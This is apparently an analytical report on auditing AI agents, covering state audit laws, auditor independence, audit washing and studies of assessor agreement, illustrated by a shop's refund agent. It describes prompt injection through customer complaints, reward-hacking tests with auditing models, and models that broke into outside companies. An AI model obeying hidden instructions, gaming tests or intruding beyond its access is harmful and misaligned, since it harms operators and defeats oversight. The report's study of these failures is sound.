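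The rules on independence address some of the conflicts that critics see in certification. A registered auditor can't evaluate a control that it helped to design or build, or assign anyone who, in the past year, had significant responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The rule on auditors who move to the company is weaker. They can't look for a job there during the audit but can accept one as soon as it ends, whereas an earlier draft made them wait 12 months. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions. An auditor who hopes to join the company soon may be reluctant to embarrass it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules.

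AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to list its findings, possible fixes, anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. This is useful because a reader can then tell whether the auditor found no problem or wasn't allowed to look. But the auditor delivers the report to the company, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it.

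Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which compels some companies to have audits. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must have audits. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days.

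Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes the yearly audit. An independent auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls, and reports significant departures. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. It must also give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can therefore read the passages redacted from the public version, an arrangement close to what Brundage and colleagues recommend.

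| Law | Who has duties | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state agency, and auditors that want its designation | Criteria for designating expert auditors, who then report each year | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law on AI | Registration, independence and full reports | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | A yearly independent audit and a published summary | 1 January 2028 |

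A weakness of the Illinois audit is that it measures compliance with a safety framework that each large developer must write and follow itself. The framework defines the thresholds at which a risk counts as catastrophic and the measures the developer will take. The act lists subjects the framework must cover but leaves much of the content to the developer, so an auditor could find that a company complied fully with an unambitious framework. Brundage and colleagues make the general point that audits need meaningful standards to audit against.

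The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would cost about as much as a single AAL-2 audit, or 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold. A large company would probably comply for other reasons, such as its reputation and government contracts, but the fine alone gives it little reason to choose a thorough audit over a quick one.

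Cooley warns its clients that an audit report can become a "roadmap" for regulators and that its findings may later serve as evidence in court. It advises them to consider how legal privilege, which can keep lawyers' communications confidential, affects the audit. This is sensible advice for clients, but for the public it means that the companies with the most serious problems have the most to gain from a narrow scope and cautious wording. The act relies on auditors to resist pressure for either.

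### The part that operators control

These laws would do little about most of the faults in the shop's refund agent. The two California acts cover AI systems of all kinds, but they regulate auditors and don't require the shop to hire one. The Illinois act requires audits only of large developers and addresses catastrophic risks, which would not include a $120 refund paid in three parts.

Suppose the developer of the shop's model paid for the deepest audit available. The auditors might learn how easily hidden instructions in a customer's message can mislead the model, which would help the shop. They wouldn't find the split refunds or the careless approvals, because the evidence of those is in the shop's own settings and records.

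Brundage and colleagues say that particular industries and uses need other assessments as well. Their focus on developers makes sense for faults that come from the model. If a developer makes its model twice as good at ignoring hidden instructions, thousands of shops that use it benefit without doing anything. But each operator sets its own permissions and approval rules, so faults in those have to be fixed one operator at a time.

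Most operators could not buy the same kind of audit either. At $2,400 a week, the split refunds would take 125 weeks to cost the shop $300,000, the low end of the estimate for AAL-1. Spending that much to find them would make no sense. The shop's auditor would find the fault within days with only read access to the payment ledger and the tool's configuration, and permission to submit a few test claims. The shop can grant all of this itself, and it has no model weights to protect.

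The principles behind the assurance levels still apply at this smaller scale. The auditor should choose which refunds to examine and check that the agent it tests has the same settings as the one serving customers. If the manager instead picks fifty well-handled complaints for review, the auditor is taking the company's word, as an AAL-1 team does.

The shop knows less when its supplier or the model's developer holds the evidence. From 2028 it may be able to read a published summary of the developer's Illinois audit and see whether the company followed its own safety framework. But it won't learn how often the model obeys an instruction hidden in a customer complaint unless the developer publishes that figure or the shop tests the model itself.

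## The case against relying on audits

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, whether the auditor is a certifier or holds a state licence. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion article in Transformer, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl argues that this will always lead auditors to put speed and cost ahead of safety. Even an honest audit could also do harm if people then trust the agent with more.

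### Scholl's argument

Scholl is attacking Fathom's version of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, in which developers choose among government-licensed verifiers. His argument has four steps:

1. Auditors compete for clients, so a strict auditor loses business to a lenient one.
2. Clients want fast, cheap approval, and their own customers may not object.
3. Penalties for careless auditing come late and are small compared with the fees.
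4. Auditors therefore do the minimum the government demands, and their approvals stop reflecting risk.

His main example, like Zeltser's, is the credit rating agencies before 2008. A bank that didn't get the top rating for a bundle of loans from one agency could go to another. The agencies had government approval, as the verifiers would.

Scholl's conclusion depends on three empirical claims, about competition, clients and penalties. He supports them with cases from finance and has no data on AI auditors. Fathom and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, have published answers to each claim, though these don't mention Scholl and some predate his article.

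### Do strict auditors lose clients?

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, predicts the opposite effect, a "race to the top" as verifiers compete to provide assurance. Either side could be right, depending on whether developers look for the best tests or the easiest ones. One way to find out would be to compare how often companies change auditors after bad reports and after good ones.

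Auditors may be reluctant to risk losing a client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and could come to depend financially on the companies they assess. Anthropic (2026), itself an AI developer, also warns of "evaluator shopping" in a set of policy proposals. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that evaluators be paid from a common fund.

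Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That is true of a plain lottery, but if only highly rated auditors can enter, they still have to compete for the rating. It is hard to work out which auditors deserve a high rating. For refund agents, an agency could compare losses at certified shops within months, but disasters are too rare for such a comparison. Suppose each model that a careful auditor approves has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and each model that a careless one approves has a 1% chance. If each auditor covers five models for ten years, the careful one has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has a 60% chance.

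In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than the mandatory checks Fathom wants for catastrophic risks.

### Do clients want an easy audit?

Scholl compares AI developers with builders, who would like weaker fire codes to save money. People who buy buildings want strict codes because they don't want their property to burn down. He thinks AI buyers may be less demanding, partly because some of the harm falls on other people.

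Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that a certificate would work as a "gold standard" seal and help safer companies win business. But Fathom concedes in its workshop account that industry demand for independent assurance is still too weak, largely because few people know about it. Some developers say they want audits, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports one example. Fathom objects, however, that OpenAI's own plan would let developers hire their auditors without a government licensing system.

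Both sides seem partly right in the shop's case. The shop loses money on every invalid refund, so it has good reason to want a supplier whose auditor tested the payment tool by attacking it. It loses little when the agent wrongly refuses a $30 claim, so it may not pay extra for an agent audited for wrongful refusals. Buyers are likely to demand strict audits of the harms they bear themselves and to care less about other harms.

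This also means that Scholl's argument applies mainly to audits that a company buys to persuade somebody else. If the shop hires an auditor to find out where its money is going, a lenient auditor is no use to it.

### Do penalties come too late?

Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. He adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain.

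An invented example shows how little such a fine can deter leniency. Suppose an auditor charges a client $1 million a year, and being strict adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing that client. Strictness then costs the auditor an average of $300,000. If leniency adds 5 points to the chance of a $745,000 fine, it costs an average of only about $37,000. The fine would have to exceed $6 million to make strictness worthwhile, or about $13 million if the auditor paid it ten years later and could earn 8% a year on the money until then.

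In a statement from Fathom, Freedman proposes holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes and letting the government revoke their licences. Losing a licence would cost a verifier much more than most fines. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Under the bill, the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make.

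The bill also deals with some of the delay by letting officials order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. They could then catch a careless verifier before a disaster. But if only three firms held licences, officials might hesitate to remove one, as Scholl says they have with accountants.

The bill is much more lenient about lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury that resulted from wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This is an odd choice given the history of credit ratings. *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) lists the rating agencies' "virtual immunity from liability" as part of the problem. The bill was still before a House committee in early September 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*).

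Scholl therefore has a good case that client-paid audits need outside supervision, but he doesn't show that supervision must fail. Most of the evidence on whether supervision works comes from credit ratings and other industries where clients pay their auditors.

### Audit washing

*Audit washing* is the use of a weak audit to appear safe. Apollo Research evaluates AI models itself, and its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists "safety washing" and false confidence among the possible limitations of audits.

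A supplier can use an audit to mislead customers without lying. It might ask an auditor to test its refund agent only with polite, ordinary complaints, or to read its policies without running the agent. If the auditor does this competently and finds nothing wrong, the supplier can write "independently audited" on its website. A shop that doesn't see the report may then assume that the auditor tried to trick the agent into paying refunds it shouldn't.

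A limited audit becomes audit washing only when the supplier presents the result as covering more than it does. A buyer who reads "we tested 200 ordinary complaints and no attacks" can arrange the attack tests separately. Suppliers with unsafe agents have the most to gain from overstating an audit's coverage, because a thorough audit would force them to make expensive repairs.

### How a good certificate can increase losses

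An audit can also increase harm even when it is thorough and accurately described. The shop may respond to a good result by giving the agent wider permissions, such as a higher payment limit or less human review. Fathom's own case for certification is that it will make AI systems "trusted, and therefore widely used". Wider use is good if the extra trust matches the improvement in the agent, but trust can easily grow by more than the agent improves.

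Suppose the shop has repaired its $50 limit, so split claims no longer get through. Each month the agent handles 2,000 claims above $50, averaging $150. It wrongly proposes to pay 40 of them, and employees catch three quarters of these mistakes. The supplier then has the agent certified and, in the process, makes repairs that halve the agent's mistakes. The manager sees the certificate and decides employees no longer need to approve anything below the $500 cap.

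| Situation | Agent's mistakes | Caught by employees | Paid | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before certification, with approval | 40 | 30 | 10 | $1,500 |
| After certification, with approval | 20 | 15 | 5 | $750 |
| After certification, without approval | 20 | 0 | 20 | $3,000 |

The agent makes half as many mistakes as before, but the shop loses twice as much. If employees catch a share c of the agent's mistakes, removing their review reduces losses only when

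mistakes after ÷ mistakes before < 1 − c.

With c at 0.75, the agent's mistakes would have to fall by more than three quarters to make up for the missing review.

The result depends on how many mistakes the review caught. In the audit of the shop, employees approved 17 of 20 unjustified requests, catching only 15%. At that rate, the shop would have been losing $5,100 a month before certification, and removing the review after certification would reduce the loss to $3,000. But if the shop kept the review and improved it until employees caught 90% of the mistakes, it would lose only $300.

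The manager may still have a financial reason to drop the review. If each approval takes three minutes and an employee costs $25 an hour, the 2,000 approvals cost $2,500 a month, slightly more than the extra $2,250 in losses. The shop can reasonably make this trade with its own money, but it is much less acceptable when the agent's mistakes hurt customers.

Raising the limit for claims paid without employee review from $50 to $500 increases the potential loss from fraud. A customer who discovers a wording that always gets the agent's approval could take $2,000 in forty claims under the old limit, and $20,000 under the new one. If the supplier has changed the model since the audit, the certificate may not apply to it.

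It is plausible that operators widen an agent's permissions after a good audit, but there seems to be no published measurement of how often they do, and the size of the effect is unknown. A careful operator can limit the damage by widening one permission at a time and checking the payment ledger before widening the next. An auditor can help by stating which permissions the agent had during the tests.

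### What else the money could buy

Scholl doesn't propose a replacement for audits. Others have suggested several measures that could do some of what audits are meant to do, although some of those who suggested them want audits too.

One alternative to relying on audits is to put limits in ordinary code that runs before an action takes effect. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, argues that fixed code should control which tools an agent can use, much as an aircraft's control systems stop a pilot from making a dangerous manoeuvre. It calls detection after the event "the wrong layer to lean on". For the shop, a payment tool that checks the total for each order would stop the split refunds however badly the model behaved, saving $2,400 a week.

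But code enforces only the rule that somebody wrote. The shop's original limit was already in code, and it failed because it counted each payment separately. Very tight limits also remove much of the reason for using an agent, since an agent that can only follow a fixed path is close to conventional automation.

Government examiners would not have to compete for clients. Anthropic suggests that a public agency could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. Gillian Hadfield disagrees in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She says adequate tests don't exist yet, and that a private market would attract the money and talent to develop them. This is a good argument for funding research, but a government could fund it directly.

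A stronger objection is that public examiners can come under political pressure. Hadfield describes how the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5 days after launch. Anthropic complained that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Hadfield takes no side and says there is no neutral way to settle the dispute. Government examiners are also unlikely to examine the shop. Even Hadfield, who wants mandatory checks for catastrophic risks, leaves "unreliable enterprise agents" to a voluntary system.

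Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm but leaves the method to them. Anthropic argues that following federal rules shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits, whereas Fathom has suggested such protection as a possible reward for certification. The case against protection is stronger, because a company that can still lose in court has a reason to fix problems its auditor missed. But courts act only after the harm, small losses rarely reach them, and a company can't pay damages greater than its assets.

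Incident reporting would help everyone learn from failures, including those at companies that had passed an audit. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. Anthropic proposes 15 days. LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports have proven insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, backed by the power to investigate.

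A reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody has noticed the incident. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed its records after a disclosure by OpenAI and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. If the bill's 72-hour deadline had applied, it would have started only after that review. The bill also defines incidents as events such as stolen model weights and loss of control, so the shop's split refunds would never appear in the reports.

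### Someone still has to check

Defenders of audits reply that these measures need checking too. Freedman and Hadfield point out that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the break-ins or confirmed what happened. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

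The argument for audits is strongest for incident reporting. A company that reports nothing may be safe, careless or dishonest, and an outsider needs access to its logs to tell which. An inspector could check the logs from a random week for incidents that the company should have reported.

The reply is only partly right about limits in code. Somebody has to test the shop's new rule, but an employee can do that by submitting a $120 claim in three parts and checking the ledger the same afternoon. The shop has good reason to want an honest answer because it bears the loss. A supplier that promises its customers the same limit has less reason to look for faults, so a customer should run the test itself or ask an outsider to.

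Courts need reliable records and expert witnesses when a case arises, but they don't need anyone to have certified the agent beforehand. Government examiners also provide outside checking, so the need for such checking is not a reason to prefer private auditors.

Defenders of audits are right that someone has to examine the controls, but the examiner doesn't have to be a firm the company chose, and the result doesn't have to be a certificate. If the shop can afford only a little outside help, it should fix the payment rule first and then pay someone for a day to try to get around it.

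## Do assessors agree, and do scores track risk?

The tester the shop hires to get around its payment rule may try a split claim in the first hour, or may never think of it. If two testers would get different results, the result depends on whom the shop hired as well as on its agent. *Reliability* is how consistently repeated assessments of the same system give the same result. *Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts later incidents. When it is high, agents with good scores go on to do less harm.

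A score can be reliable without predicting later losses. Two careful assessors can agree perfectly that the shop's approval step is present while customers keep getting around it by splitting their claims. But low reliability limits how well a score can predict. In standard test theory, if a share r of the variation in scores comes from real differences between agents and the rest is noise, the correlation between scores and later losses can't exceed √r. If r is 0.25, for example, the correlation can be at most 0.5.

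### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two assessors each examine the same 100 refund agents, pass half of them, and give the same verdict on 80. That sounds good, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the assessors achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

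A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Chance agreement is higher when one verdict is much more common than the other. If each assessor passes 95 of the 100 agents, they would agree on about 90.5% by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. Each assessor failed five agents, but only one agent failed both assessments. For a client who is paying to have faults found, that small overlap should matter more than the 92% agreement.

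Raw agreement percentages are hard to interpret because assessors can agree by chance. Bhaladhare's (2026) master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, tested an AI audit tool on three invented deployments with 30 controls each. Two human assessors agreed on 72.2% of the 90 control scores, and the tool agreed with the human consensus on 81.1%. The two humans' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.60 if chance agreement was 30% and about 0.44 if it was 50%. The assessors worked from evidence prepared for the experiment. Real company records are usually less tidy, which would probably lower agreement.

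### Thirty agents, judged more than once

Naik and colleagues published the first trial of AgentStripes in October 2026, covering 30 agents whose code is public, including coding assistants, business agents and toolkits for building agents. Three language-model judges rated each agent on 40 capabilities, and fixed rules turned the ratings into a level.

Each judge saw a dossier of at most 90,000 characters, which held between 8 and 26 files, while the largest project had 1,398. Judges had instructions to abstain when the answer might be in a file outside the dossier, and a capability needed two accepted ratings to count. Nobody ran the agents, so no agent could earn more than two stripes.

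The assessment placed 17 agents at one stripe and one at two. It could not decide a level for the other 12, which got a range such as "zero to one stripe". Naik and colleagues traced these ranges to 22 missing ratings on the capabilities that control the gates. In every case, the material the judges needed was in the project but not in the dossier. It was usually a code file, such as the one that sets the limit on repeated steps. The undecided results therefore reflect a limit of the assessment and are weak evidence about the quality of the 12 agents.

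New panels of judges then reassessed some of the agents. In one comparison the dossier stayed the same, and in another most of the dossiers changed because the researchers had revised the software that compiles them.

| | Same dossier | Changed dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Agents compared | 30 | 22 |
| Agents with the same level both times | 27 | 11 |
| Number expected by chance | about 16 | about 10 |
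| Kappa for levels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Alpha for ratings that both panels gave | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The last row uses *Krippendorff's alpha*, an agreement measure related to kappa that can handle several raters and missing ratings and can count near misses as partial agreement. It stayed high even when the dossiers changed, so the judges mostly agreed about capabilities that both panels could rate. The levels changed because often only one panel could rate a capability that controls a gate. One missing rating can leave a whole gate undecided, but the calculation of alpha leaves it out. Reporting only the alpha of 0.81 would therefore have made the method look much more reliable than it was.

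The same could happen at the shop. One assessor might ask for the payment ledger and another for the policy documents. Both could read their material correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the approval step. CASE wouldn't detect this, because its two assessors score separately but use the same evidence, collected in an earlier step. A better check would have each assessor gather evidence independently.

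Agreement also varied a lot between capabilities. When one judge found a shortfall in the control of consequential actions, such as a missing approval step, another judge agreed about 82% of the time. Agreement fell to 42% for shortfalls in keeping outside text separate from instructions, and to 25% for shortfalls in reporting errors instead of hiding them. Any of these shortfalls can hold an agent at one stripe, so some one-stripe verdicts deserve much more trust than others.

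Even the good results may be too optimistic. All the judges came from one family of models, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, and no human rated the agents for comparison. Software confirmed that 99% of the passages the judges quoted were in the files, but nobody has checked whether those passages support the ratings.

Scores depend on the scoring rules as well as on the assessors. After seeing early results, Naik and colleagues changed how the method treats missing evidence. Under the old rules, 26 agents had one stripe and four had two. Under the new rules, with the same ratings, nine had none, 20 had one and one had two, counting undecided agents at the bottom of their range. Lowering the safety gate from "adequate" to "basic" would change the level of 13 of the 30 agents. In contrast, none of 2,000 random variations of the weights, evidence credits and similar settings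 changed the level of more than one agent.

Naik and colleagues found no other maturity, readiness or governance model for agents with published results on agreement about its levels. Their own model did badly when the evidence changed, but they measured and published the problem. A buyer who receives a level from one of the other models cannot tell whether a second assessment would give the same one.

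### Sixty-two incidents sorted by layer

Telukunta and colleagues support their four-layer scheme with a study of 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents. They assigned each failure to the earliest layer whose controls could have stopped it and listed any other layers that contributed. They used a language model to extract the facts from the sources and fixed rules to assign a layer based on those facts.

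Kappa was 0.83 when the same model read 363 candidate reports under two differently worded prompts, and 0.643 when models from two companies read them under the same prompt. The two companies' models agreed on 331 of the 363 candidates (91%), but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because most candidates didn't qualify as agent incidents.

Most of the disagreements were about whether a system counted as an agent, not about which layer had failed. Settling them increased the collection from 50 incidents to 62. The first author made every final decision, so that person's view of what an agent is strongly affected the evidence.

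Of the 62 incidents, 52 were assigned to the single-agent layer. The coding rule favours that layer, because it counts an incident as a single-agent failure when a better-designed agent and a more attentive supervisor could each have stopped it. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge this and base their main conclusion on the contributing layers instead. They found at least one in 51 incidents (82%) and conclude that controls on single agents are not enough.

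The two companies' models agreed least on these contributing layers. Their average overlap was 0.173, so of all the contributing layers that either model listed for an incident, both listed only about 17%. For comparison, if one model lists supervision and fleet operations and the other lists fleet operations and interactions, the overlap is one in three, which is above the average. Many failures plausibly involve several layers, but the counts for particular combinations should be treated with caution.

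The study also can't show whether scores predict incidents. That would require the operators' scores from before their agents failed, and scores for similar operators whose agents did not.

### Thirty-five deployments in the lowest band

In a second study, Telukunta and colleagues used the CASE index itself to score 35 companies' agent deployments from public case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. Every score was between 0 and 0.125, which is in the first band, since the second starts at 0.25. They conclude that companies are leaving the interactions between their agents ungoverned.

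The result depends on how they treated missing information. They applied the CASE rule on undocumented controls to public sources, so a control that no company had written about counted as absent. They found no evidence of any control on interacting agents at any of the 35 companies, so that layer scored zero every time. With one layer at zero and the others at a, b and c, the index becomes

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (a + b + c + 0)/4 = 0.1 × (a + b + c).

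Perfect scores in the other three layers would therefore give only 0.30. To leave the lowest band, the three scores must add up to 2.5, an average of about 0.83. This average is above the 0.75 band, which already requires documents for every type of control in a layer. Few companies would publish that much about their defences, partly because attackers could read it too.

Most of the deployments were far below that level. Of the 35, 28 had the same scores, 0.25 in three layers and zero for interactions, which gives an index of 0.075. If each had published evidence of two of the eight types of interaction control, that layer would have scored 0.25 and the index would have risen to 0.25, enough for the second band. The finding that all 35 are in the lowest band therefore shows little more than that none of these 28 companies had published evidence of two such controls.

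Telukunta and colleagues also use the rule of 3/n, which applies to clean test runs too, to estimate that fewer than 8.6% of comparable deployments have any control on interactions. But that limit applies only to controls that companies mention in public. Suppose half of all deployments had such controls, but only one in twenty of those companies described them publicly. The chance of finding none among 35 would be 0.975³⁵, or about 41%, so the study's result is quite compatible with interaction controls being common.

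Their conclusion has some independent support. They also reviewed the documentation of 22 tools for running agents and found that none fully covered interactions between agents and only three partly covered them. Companies are less likely to have controls they can't buy, though they can build some, such as a shared refund record, with ordinary software. Some of the deployments may also have only one agent, and so no interactions to control.

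The real level of control may well be low, but this study can't measure how low. Its scores also couldn't be much use for prediction, because 28 of the 35 deployments have the same index score, which can't distinguish which of them will have incidents. Telukunta and colleagues don't report how well assessors agreed on the layer scores, so nobody knows whether a second team searching the same public sources would have found more.

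### How much depends on the auditor

An auditor who attacks an agent creates part of the evidence, so differences between auditors can be even larger. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students on one university course looked for failures in the same AI shopping assistant. Most had never tried to break an AI system. Each worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with a second AI that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted the reports. About half had the AI help first.

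On average, 4.0% of an auditor's probes succeeded without help and 14.2% with it. Thirty auditors did better with help and six did worse. The remaining 35 had no success in either round, so the shop would have received a clean report from any of them on an agent that others had made fail.

Some of this was bad luck, because each person made only about three or four attempts per round. Across all auditors, 11 of 248 probes succeeded without AI help and 51 of 310 with it. If all had been equally skilled, about 28 of the 71 would still have found nothing in either round. Skill may explain the rest, but the shop could reduce the role of luck by paying for more attempts. At these success rates, an auditor needs about 66 independent probes for a 95% chance of at least one success without AI help, and about 17 with it.

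Auditors also differed in what they tried. Without help, only two of the 71 asked the assistant directly for private information, and only two claimed a professional status to get around a restriction. A clean report from an auditor who tried neither would have given no evidence about those weaknesses. With help, at least four people tried each type of attack, and the average auditor used 3.3 types, compared with 2.5 without help.

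Auditors also gave higher severity ratings when they had AI help, rating 43% of assisted probes as high or critical, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. Better attacks may have exposed worse failures, but the auditors also relied heavily on the software. When it flagged a failure, they chose the same category 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. Two auditors who use the same software may therefore agree because they both accepted its suggestions. A firm that advertises high agreement between its auditors should say whether they reached their verdicts before seeing the software's output.

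Fully automated auditors have the same problem. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a situation to provoke bad behaviour in another, and further models grade the result. The study mainly tested whether extra background material makes the auditing model more effective, but its results also show how much depends on the choice of auditor.

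Two auditing models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, tested the same two target models for *reward hacking*, which here meant using improper workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. A panel of three other models graded the behaviour from 1 to 10. The two targets averaged 4.8 and 3.9 when Grok 4.5 was the auditor, but both stayed near the bottom of the scale when GPT-5.6 Sol was. A developer who used only GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that neither model had a problem with reward hacking.

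The background material also had a large effect on scores. When Grok 4.5 was given a real software project to make its scenarios more realistic, the scores of 4.8 and 3.9 fell to 1.3 and 1.8. When the auditors were instead given records of how the targets had behaved on a related test, scores rose for every combination of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the summary of the paper describing that test produced most of the same rise. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on two other behaviours, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who wants a bad code change.

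The three graders read the same transcripts and agreed moderately well, with an alpha between 0.63 and 0.75. As with AgentStripes, the larger differences came from the choice of what to examine. The transcripts came from simulated coding jobs, not tests of an operator's controls, but an auditor who attacks the shop's agent also chooses what to examine. The audit report should therefore name the auditing model and describe its instructions and background material, so someone else can repeat the audit with a different auditor.

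### Whether scores forecast incidents

Nobody has tested whether AgentStripes or CASE scores are linked to later incidents. Naik and colleagues state that their trial doesn't connect levels to outcomes, and that any claim that more stripes mean fewer failures would be unsupported until somebody does a proper study. Telukunta and colleagues don't compare CASE scores with later incidents either. They mention another maturity model in which higher maturity is associated with fewer incidents, but only in a simulation.

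The nearest evidence in the review by Naik and colleagues concerns CLEAR, a framework that scores agents on cost, speed, reliability and other measures taken from actual runs. Fifteen people in charge of company deployments judged how ready the agents were for use, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.83 with CLEAR's overall score, compared with 0.41 with accuracy alone. This suggests that the score reflects what practitioners look for. But practitioners can be wrong about which agents are safe, and they may overlook faults that the score doesn't measure either.

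In the AgentStripes trial, agents tended to score higher when the judges could rate more of their capabilities (rank correlation of 0.69). This held even for a group of capabilities that the judges could rate in nearly every agent. Well-organised projects may be safer, but the score may also partly measure how easy a project is to read, which would make it a poor guide to later harm.

Naik and colleagues have proposed a study to test whether scores track risk. Independent assessors would first score a new set of agents under rules fixed in advance. People who don't know the scores would then inject faults and attack the agents. One prediction is that agents held back by the safety gate will commit more violations than agents with equally high scores that pass it. The difference would have to be at least ten percentage points to support the prediction. The study would also use records of real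 incidents where available.

Laboratory attacks are a sensible place to start, because serious incidents are too rare for a small study. If 10% of low-scoring agents and 5% of high-scoring ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need to follow about 435 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Wrong refunds are much more common, so a study of refund agents could produce an answer sooner and with fewer operators.

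Such a study would have to measure harm separately from reported incidents, because better controls also reveal more incidents. For example, one shop might make 100 wrong refunds a month and notice 20, while another with better controls makes 50 but notices 40 with the help of its logs. If researchers relied on the incidents each shop reported, the safer shop would look twice as bad, and a good score would seem to predict more harm. To avoid this, they could draw a random sample of refunds from each shop's payment ledger and have people who don't know the shops' scores check each one against the returns policy.

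## Does an independent auditor report more faults?

A commercial auditor who hopes for next year's contract may have a reason to hide a successful attack, unlike the students who attacked the shopping assistant. Independence should remove that reason, but an auditor with no financial tie to the shop may still depend on the manager to pick which refunds they see.

### Six questions about independence

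A buyer told that an assessment was independent can ask who chose and paid the assessor, who set the scope, who granted access, who controls publication, and what else the assessor sells. The table gives the answers for the shop's self-assessment, an AIUC-1 certificate, and an *embedded evaluator* (an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's). The evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It began this kind of work at one developer in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

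| | Self-assessment at the shop | AIUC-1 certificate | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The shop | The supplier, from auditors that AIUC accredits | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The shop | The supplier | METR raises its own money |
| Who sets the scope | The shop | The supplier and the auditor, within AIUC's requirements | METR chooses its methods and criteria |
| Who grants access | The shop | The supplier | Anthropic, which withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
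| Who controls publication | The shop | The supplier decides who sees the full report | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| What else the assessor sells | Nothing, but staff depend on the shop for pay and promotion | AIUC also sells insurance and helps with repairs | METR is a nonprofit, but needs developers to let it back in |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the limits on METR's access and publication. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to pay for risk assessments.

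METR is more independent than the certifier in who pays and who publishes. But in all three columns, the organisation being assessed chooses the assessor. Even an evaluator with ample funding of its own can lose access if the developer chooses another one the next year.

### The Gujarat experiment

Independent and dependent auditors are hard to compare because a company with something to hide may choose a different auditor than a company with nothing to hide. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by randomly assigning some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat a more independent auditor.

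In Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in water and air, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw certification from auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

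The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Of these, 240 kept the ordinary system and 233 got a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
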